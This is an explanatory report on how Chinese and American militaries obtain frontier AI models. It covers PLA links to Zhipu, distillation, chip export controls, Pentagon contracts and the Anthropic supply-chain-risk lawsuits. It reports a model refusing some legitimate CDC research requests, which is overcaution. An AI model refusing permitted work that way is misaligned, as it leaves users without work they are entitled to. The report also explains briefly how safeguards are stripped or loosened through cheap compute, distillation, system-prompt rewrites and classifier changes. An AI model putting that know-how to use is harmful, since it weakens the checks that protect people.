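- They report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. They understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. This is a factual claim, but outsiders cannot easily check it.
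- They infer, with "moderate confidence", that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company. The report does not describe what the visitors discussed, according to IANS.

The bureau did not need the visits to obtain Zhipu's published models. The foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

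If the visits took place as described, the officers may have wanted something that Zhipu had not published, such as an unreleased model or help adapting one. They may also have come for a sales meeting or a security inspection. The public evidence is not enough to tell which. Seyfferth (2026), summarizing Bloomberg's reporting in German, adds that four of Zhipu's founders worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that Britain's MI5 considers close to Chinese intelligence. That suggests an older connection to the security services but reveals little about the visits. IANS reports no response from Zhipu.

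The committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. If the two companies kept the weights of their best models private, the PLA would need their cooperation to use them, and the companies would know they had a military customer. A law could then regulate the sale. Once a developer has published a model, there is no sale to regulate, so a rule meant to keep the model from the army has to apply before publication.

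### American models in Chinese military research

Some of the models in this chain are partly American. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the laboratory's request for H100 chips is probably DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. If so, Meta's weights reached a PLA laboratory without Meta dealing with the laboratory or DeepSeek. Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company that studied the PLA's use of AI for intelligence, thinks it very likely that the PLA uses models from Meta and OpenAI alongside Chinese ones.

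OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, but Chinese military researchers can still use those models' outputs to train their own, a method called distillation. A researcher sends a strong model many questions, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model costs far less to run and can fit on a local computer or even a drone. It may also lack the original's safeguards, because the researcher decides which answers to copy.

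Reuters reported in July 2026 that researchers linked to the PLA had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defense systems (Baptista, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, 2026). The report drew on research by the Jamestown Foundation, whose fellow Sunny Cheung had analysed more than 60 papers. Cheung said the researchers were trying to transfer "expensive, proprietary reasoning" into small models they could control (The News International, *Chinese military researchers are using US AI models to train defense systems*, 2026). The papers describe research, which may be far from deployment. China rejects American complaints about distillation as AI "hegemonism" and says American companies have done similar things.

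The PLA can benefit less directly from commercial distillation. If a developer copies abilities from a closed American model and then publishes its own model's weights, the PLA can download the model. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the improvements in its Kimi K3 model and attributes them to a new architecture.

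### Sixteen H100s and the trade in American chips

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. According to McFaul and Bresnick, the PLA still published hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Some were for restricted chips and others for chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell. Most units wanted the chips on their own premises, but renting computing time lets a unit use restricted chips without importing them. In July 2024, one unit requested 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

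The request for sixteen H100s in May 2025 gives an idea of what a small number of chips can do. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision of two bytes per weight, so two chips are enough to run it. Fine-tuning all the weights takes much more memory, because the chips must also store the corrections to each weight. A common estimate is 16 bytes per weight:

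16 × (70 × 10⁹) bytes ≈ 1,120 gigabytes

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The laboratory may therefore have planned to adapt the model to its own data, although it could also have wanted the extra chips to serve more users or run other software.

The same sixteen chips are far too few to train a frontier model. If each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for training, together they would need around 50 years to perform the roughly 10²⁵ operations that DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. A PLA laboratory with a modest budget can adapt the models that companies publish, but it depends on those companies to train new frontier models.

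Other records point to continued demand for Nvidia's products. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* that units linked to the PLA repeatedly sought A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development, according to a summary on a Taiwanese news site (吳, 2026, *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*). Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under American sanctions, recently bought H200s and rented computing power. Reuters had earlier found 35 patent applications that mentioned the use of A100s by academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons". Over the same period, those institutions filed 15 AI patents that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not tell whether they had acquired the Nvidia chips before the restrictions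 began.

In July 2026 The Wire China, a business magazine, investigated resellers by comparing Nvidia's public list of more than 120 Chinese partner companies with government procurement records. At least 23 of the companies had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the US Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them, or other buyers with military links. The buyers included five of the Seven Sons, subsidiaries of three of China's largest defence contractors and a unit of the PLA.

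The records do not show that every deal involved Nvidia products, and a winning bid does not prove that the goods were delivered. The average contract was worth about $250,000, which would buy about eight H100s at the price that Scher and colleagues give, if all of it were spent on chips. In some tenders, buyers did ask for Nvidia chips or for products that matched those chips' specifications.

Nvidia responds that the PLA does not want its chips. Jensen Huang, who led the company until 2026, said that China's military "simply can't rely" on American technology because of the security risk. The procurement requests show that some units do want the chips, although many other requests in the same collection require domestic technology. Nvidia also argues that China has millions of chips of its own, more than enough for every military use. Its spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters that small quantities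 of old, second-hand products would not enable anything new.

This second argument is fairly strong for running existing models. Six Huawei chips appear to be enough to run Tianji, and Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was making more use of contractors that claimed to use only Chinese hardware. Huawei declined to comment on military use of its chips. The argument is much weaker for training models. The USCC found that Chinese chips still lag well behind American ones and that China has a considerable shortage of computing power, which it attributes mainly to export controls.

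The Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wire China that the United States was using national security as a pretext to blacklist Chinese companies. After the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to licensed Chinese customers, the Chinese government blocked its companies from importing them, and only a small number of sales had gone through by July 2026. 吳 reported that in November Nvidia said it would stop shipping the H200 and related products to China.

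The PLA's language models come from commercial developers, so restrictions on those developers may affect the PLA more than a ban on direct military sales would. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing the developers would also slow the PLA. A new American rule will test this argument. Since 19 November 2026, it has covered certain overseas data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of advanced computing. Operators that already provided this access must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

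VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already late and that the curbs could delay it into 2027 or beyond. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. The effect will depend on how well Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on this, and Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether systems using Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

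The rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they work for the PLA, so American officials do not have to prove that a particular developer is helping the PLA. The rule does not affect models those companies have already published.

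## The Pentagon's contracts with American frontier developers

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI keep the weights of their best models private, so the Pentagon cannot just download them. It needs an agreement with the developer or with a cloud company that holds rights to the model. Until a few years ago, the developers' rules discouraged such agreements.

OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Meta's terms for its open-weight Llama models also banned military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Later that month, Hays (2024) reported in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies, from Meta to OpenAI* that the leading developers were starting or deepening relationships with the Pentagon. In 2025, Google dropped its promise not to offer AI for surveillance or for technologies whose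 main purpose is to injure people, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

OpenAI's ban had not kept its models out of the Pentagon. TechRadar cites several OpenAI employees who said the Pentagon had earlier used the models through Microsoft. The ban evidently did not bind Microsoft, which held a Pentagon contract and its own licence to OpenAI's technology.

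### From prototypes to secret networks

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. A month later it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. All four are "other transaction agreements", a type of contract that lets the Pentagon commission prototypes without following most of its ordinary purchasing rules.

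The office wanted "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks as well as advising on them. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* says that the money was for widely available commercial technology rather than custom research by defence contractors. Douglas Matty, the head of the office, said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* that the department would use "commercially available solutions" for warfighting, intelligence and office work. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the office had checked the four models for safety before signing, officials did not give a full answer.

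Military personnel mostly use these models through GenAI.mil, a website that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It first offered Google's Gemini. *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that more than 1.3 million people had used the site by 1 May 2026. Two months later, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the number at almost 1.7 million. Neither figure measures how often people return to the site.

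On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a government version of xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its generative AI portal. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) had reported an early July date, so ChatGPT arrived almost two months late. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the release. Both products are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). ChatGPT Mil is meant for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

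Users disagree about how much GenAI.mil helps. One official told Vincent (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026) that a commercial model at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let this official build agents or connect the model to an email inbox. Specialist teams seem to have more freedom. Captain Ryan Hetrick leads a task force that builds tools for military units on GenAI.mil and other platforms. He said in November that one of its agents had cut a cyber task in the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). Nobody outside the Pentagon appears to have checked either set of figures.

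Separate agreements cover classified work. OpenAI signed one on 27 February 2026, and Google agreed to classified use in late April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for its Level 6 and Level 7 networks, and Oracle soon became the eighth. OpenAI confirmed that its listing referred to its existing deal, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and it was unclear how much the new agreements changed for them. The Pentagon therefore gained less new access that day than the announcement suggests.

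Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which merged with xAI earlier in the year, supply closed frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the computing power that models run on, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Nvidia and a start-up called Reflection offer open models, although Reflection had not yet released one when it signed. Anthropic is not among the eight because it had quarrelled with the Pentagon over permitted uses of its models.

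After that quarrel, the Pentagon had to find out how easily it could change suppliers. Anthropic's Claude had been one of the few models available for classified work, mostly inside Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that the military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said relying on a single model had been a mistake. Michael had an interest in making the change sound easy. If his figure is roughly right, though, the military can replace any one developer within months, but only with another from the same small group of companies.

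### What the released papers require of the companies

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents include the four 2025 agreements and later amendments, and many are heavily redacted.

Each company agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses include combat, automated decisions, intelligence and logistics. All four contracts also provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in fields including cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Each company therefore has to keep working on its product with the Pentagon after delivering the first version.

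Information flows in both directions under the contracts. The Pentagon may give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what future models will probably be able to do. They comment on its AI strategy, run seminars, and send engineers and policy staff to tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined crisis. Google also agreed to report on the AI tactics of America's adversaries.

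Under one provision, the Pentagon's briefings on missions and threats may "inform development / release of technologies". This appears to let a company use what it learns from the military in deciding what to build, and possibly what to sell to everyone else. The papers, as The Intercept describes them, do not show that any commercial model has changed as a result. But a legislature that exempted military projects from a ban and wanted to keep them separate from civilian development would have to decide whether engineers could use what they learned from the briefings in their civilian work.

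The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, so that new capabilities do not take the Pentagon by surprise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objects that this lets developers judge their own products. In her view, their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured speculative dangers that suit the companies. The conflict of interest is real, but a developer knows more than any outsider about its unreleased models, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask for forecasts. It could rely on them more if it also paid someone independent to check them.

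OpenAI's amendment of 27 February goes furthest in mixing company and government staff. It allows OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help government employees install and use the system. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region of the world. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents this as a safeguard, because engineers with security clearances would be close enough to notice misuse. An engineer who helps a command use the model can also see what the command does with it, but may not be able to stop it.

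Officials redacted much of the most important information, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Later versions of the contracts add new products that the companies must deliver, but the descriptions are blacked out. A section of OpenAI's February amendment headed "System Oversight" is entirely redacted. The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI, but those companies may have oversight terms in their agreements for classified networks, which the government had not yet handed over in September.

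OpenAI has published some of its terms, which allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to limits on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. After criticism, the company announced on 2 March that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before they could use its services. Access therefore depends on which part of the military is using the system. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he doubted the wording, since excluding those agencies would seem to keep the model out of urgent intelligence analysis in wartime. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, but the difficulty he describes is practical. Combat units depend on intelligence from the excluded agencies, and the published terms do not explain how the two would share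 a system that only one of them may use.

Less is known about the other agreements for classified work. The Decoder presumes that the other seven companies accepted the same terms of use as OpenAI. A person familiar with one of the agreements told reporters in May that it called for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), calls this way of governing military AI "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Citizens also cannot read the rules when officials redact the contracts.

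### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Developers train commercial models to refuse certain requests, including some that are routine for an army. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refused to help rank targets for drone strikes when The Intercept asked it to.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, P00003, that lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the products OpenAI was to test and refine. The document defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", but it does not list the requests they should stop refusing.

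Whether OpenAI signed that definition is in dispute, but several facts suggest that it did. The lawsuit was only for final contracts, and none of the released pages was marked as a draft. Both sides signed a separate paper on 6 February that records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer also at first confirmed that the document containing the definition was the signed version.

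Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and afterwards wrote that the document was not final. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and took it out after the company rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier contract contained it. The government promised to release the correct document but gave no date. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading, but officials redacted all the text beneath it, so it does not settle the matter either.

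By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. The phrase could also mean something narrower, such as a model that answers questions about lawful targeting but still refuses to help design a biological weapon. OpenAI's public assurances fit the narrower reading. The company says it does not supply models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training, but it does not say its military models refuse as often as its commercial ones.

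### How a military version differs from the commercial model

A developer can make a military version of a model without repeating the expensive stage of training. The developer starts with the base model that its commercial products use, then changes some or all of the layers around it.

One of these layers is fine-tuning, for example on answers to questions that the consumer version would decline. An easier method is to rewrite the system prompt, a block of instructions that the software places before every conversation. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the developer can reverse it in minutes. The developer can also adjust its classifiers, separate programs that scan questions and answers and block those that break a rule. Any one of these changes can make the same model refuse far less often, and a user who sees only the answers usually cannot tell which one the developer made.

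The last difference is where the model runs. OpenAI's agreement allows it to run only in cloud data centres, not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need the model on board. But a weapon with a working data link could still receive instructions from a model in a data centre. Preventing that depends on OpenAI's classifiers, its staff and the terms of the contract.

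The public record is uneven on all of these points:

| Part of the system | What is documented | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GenAI.mil offers versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which all have commercial counterparts | Which base model each version uses |
| Fine-tuning | The four 2025 contracts call for "refinement" of frontier models | Whether this changed any weights, and on what data |
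| Refusals | OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safety software | How often any military version refuses, and what |
| Hosting | The GenAI.mil versions are cleared for Level 5, and eight companies have agreements for Levels 6 and 7 | Where the classified copies run, and who can reach the weights |

The military and commercial products very probably share base models, though the Pentagon has not said so. Each 2025 contract is capped at $200 million, which would probably not pay for building a separate leading model from scratch. Michael also said in September that Maven's users liked "the newer versions" of ChatGPT, which suggests that improvements in the commercial product soon reach the military.

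Other developers have disclosed even less about what they change. Reason cites a report in The Verge that Claude's models for government use have "looser guardrails". Anthropic has published the statement of values it uses to train Claude, called a "constitution", but not the modified versions for government models. A researcher at the Cato Institute told Reason that xAI had released "startlingly little documentation" about Grok's values. While defending its own contract, OpenAI said that competitors had weakened their models' safeguards for national security work, but it did not name them.

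New purchasing rules may tell officials, if not the public, more about the models they buy. A Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 carries out a Trump administration policy that federal agencies should buy only "unbiased" language models. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, purchasing officers may ask for information about a model's training, tests and safeguards. Under the White House rules behind the memo, a vendor that resells another company's model may have to disclose the fine-tuning, system prompts and filters it has added, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) explains. The White House rules do not apply to national security systems, though agencies may follow them there, so the military versions about which least is known may escape the new disclosure.

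### Computers that military and commercial users share

The largest cloud companies sell computing to the public and run separate, more secure services for the government. OpenAI's models reach federal customers through Microsoft and Amazon. ChatGPT Gov, a version customised for federal agencies, runs on Microsoft's Azure, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI lists its programming tool Codex and its developer interface as cleared for Level 5 on GovCloud, Amazon's service for government customers.

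Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* reports that Google's 2025 contract gave the Pentagon access to the company's own AI chips and to a version of its cloud cleared for Level 6. This version is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. A bank and an intelligence analyst would use separate physical machines with the same chip design and much of the same software, and both would depend on Google's engineers to keep them working.

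This arrangement makes a ban on training harder to verify. A secret cloud is a large cluster of chips built by a commercial company, and the military has strong reasons to keep out the inspectors whom Scher and colleagues propose.

At the national laboratories, companies supply models to run on government-owned computers. OpenAI says it is deploying models at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, partly to "bolster national security readiness". In January 2025 it announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from all three laboratories can use. The laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons, but they belong to the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon. An exemption for "the armed forces" would therefore not obviously cover them, even though they do military work.

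Commercial data centres may soon stand on military land as well. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Pentagon to find suitable sites on its bases and lease them to data-centre developers. In October 2025 the Air Force invited proposals for land at five bases. Under such a lease the company builds and owns the data centre, and the military is mainly its landlord. An exemption from a ban for "military facilities" could therefore cover a private company's training run because the data centre is on a base.

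### How small a customer the military is

The four contracts of 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million, about a ninth of what the hardware for xAI's Colossus cost. OpenAI's share, spread evenly over two years, would be $100 million a year. Breaking Defense noted that in June 2025 the company reported $10 billion in annualised revenue, which is its current monthly or quarterly income projected over a full year:

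$100 million ÷ $10 billion = 1%

OpenAI's revenue has grown considerably since then, so the same contract would now be a smaller share of it. Three months before the award, the company had raised $40 billion from investors, 200 times the contract's ceiling.

A contract's ceiling is only the most that the Pentagon may spend. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, shows that by the end of March 2026 the government had committed about $2.0 million to OpenAI's agreement, or 1% of the announced value. It had also extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. Google's award began with a commitment of the same size, according to EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). A much less publicised agreement between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, for "AI platform training", was worth $3.5 million, and a separate HigherGov record lists it as fully funded.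 The Pentagon may have paid more through classified contracts, or through cloud companies that bill it for using the models. The amounts on public record would cover very little of the cost of a frontier model.

Investors and civilian customers pay for the research, and the military buys the resulting models for a tiny fraction of what they cost to develop. A ban that stopped companies from building better models for civilians would remove most of that money, even if they could still legally work for the military. The government would then have to pay for the next model itself, which it could afford to do despite the military's small share of the market today. The Pentagon's budget is roughly a trillion dollars a year, so a $500 million training run would take 0.05% of it, although new data centres would cost many times more than the run.

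### What Congress asked about artificial general intelligence

Congress has told the Pentagon to prepare for much more capable systems. A 2025 Senate bill called for an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee inside the department. Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense*, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that may match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

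The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American officer, were to lead the committee together. The bill gave it five tasks:

- analyse how AI models and related technologies are developing towards AGI;
- assess how far America's adversaries have come;
- study what AGI could do for the military and what it would mean for the department;
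- write a strategy for adopting it, with ethical and policy limits, measurable goals and an estimate of the resources required;
- analyse the threat from adversaries' AGI and plan how to counter it.

Congress enacted a version of the proposal in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1535 names the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and keeps the same two leaders and the 1 April 2026 deadline for setting it up. The committee's work still includes the path to AGI, and its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

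The Senate bill also suggests that its drafters expected private companies to build such a system. Under the bill, the adoption strategy would cover partnerships with private companies and new ways to pay for AGI, such as purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees. A government offers those to a supplier and would not need them for a model that its own employees trained on its own machines.

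## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's models were the first from a frontier developer to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. In 2026, Anthropic became the first American company that the Pentagon labelled a "supply-chain risk", after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits followed over how hard the government may pressure a developer that will sell to the military only on certain conditions, and they had opposite results.

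### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Much of the military's classified use of Claude was inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that Maven has supported strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and that Palantir owns it although taxpayers paid to develop it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest public account of the dispute in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, under a special usage policy. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

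Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model once the military had installed it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an officer had used Claude to track Americans on a large scale, the company would probably not have known.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording by email for three months.

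### From ultimatum to designation

Some writers date the designation to February and others to March because Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced it on social media on 27 February and signed the formal documents on 3 March. The table follows the California court's account. The later date for the removal order comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

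| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon AI contract |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in a public statement |
| 27 February | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the designation |
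| 2 March | Michael completes a four-page memo justifying it |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives notice |
| 5 or 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Claude's removal within 180 days |

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then threatened to label the company a risk to national security. He also threatened to declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with the first threat. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business. Hegseth did not invoke it, so no court has decided whether it can be used this way.

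Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Amodei had already offered to help with a transition. Hegseth's post went further than Trump's, barring every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. It also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

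### The two laws behind the label

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it feared that suppliers in a global industry might plant malicious code in military systems. The law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system, such as a network used for intelligence, command or weapons. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for those systems, but he must first determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

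The other is section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the section covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the supplier need not be an adversary.

Under the 2018 Act, the Pentagon can order contractors and subcontractors to keep Anthropic's products out of their work for the department. A contractor must remove Claude, or certify that it does not use Claude, only when a contracting officer tells it to in writing. A software company that serves both the army and a bank can therefore keep using Claude for the bank. Hegseth's post would have forbidden that, but government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised such a broad boycott.

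### What the two courts held

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, hears challenges under the 2018 Act.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and the Fifth by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, and found that arguing openly over contract terms is not sabotage. She also found that Hegseth had failed to explain which milder measures he had considered.

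Lin also found that Michael's main technical claim was wrong. The government stopped arguing that Anthropic could access a model already on military systems and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. But the Pentagon tests each new Claude model and decides when to install it. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference during a war, as MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable. They held that the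 2018 Act does not require malicious intent, a reading that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson rejected in her dissent.

The majority relied partly on two incidents, and both look less serious in Lin's account:

- Claude had refused some requests from researchers at another agency. This was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.
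- Anthropic had objected to a military operation, on the majority's reading. Lin found only that an Anthropic executive had "questioned" Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software vendor. The record did not show why, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Apart from either incident, the majority has a broader concern that a model trained to refuse some requests may refuse at a dangerous moment, and that no set of tests covers every situation. "This is a fundamental black box", Rao said at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But the same is true of every developer's models. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, so the concern is a weak reason for excluding only Anthropic.

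The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that officials were retaliating for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought they were reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the majority's view could let the government use the 2018 Act against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

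On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

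As of early December 2026, the request appears to be undecided. The designation under the 2018 Act therefore remains in force, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation and the orders that other agencies issued to carry out Trump's ban.

### How hard Claude was to remove

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The Pentagon had a harder job because Claude was built into systems that units were using in operations. Engineers had to replace it with another company's model, and the Pentagon tests models before approving them for operational use.

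The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in its war with Iran even after its talks with the company had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

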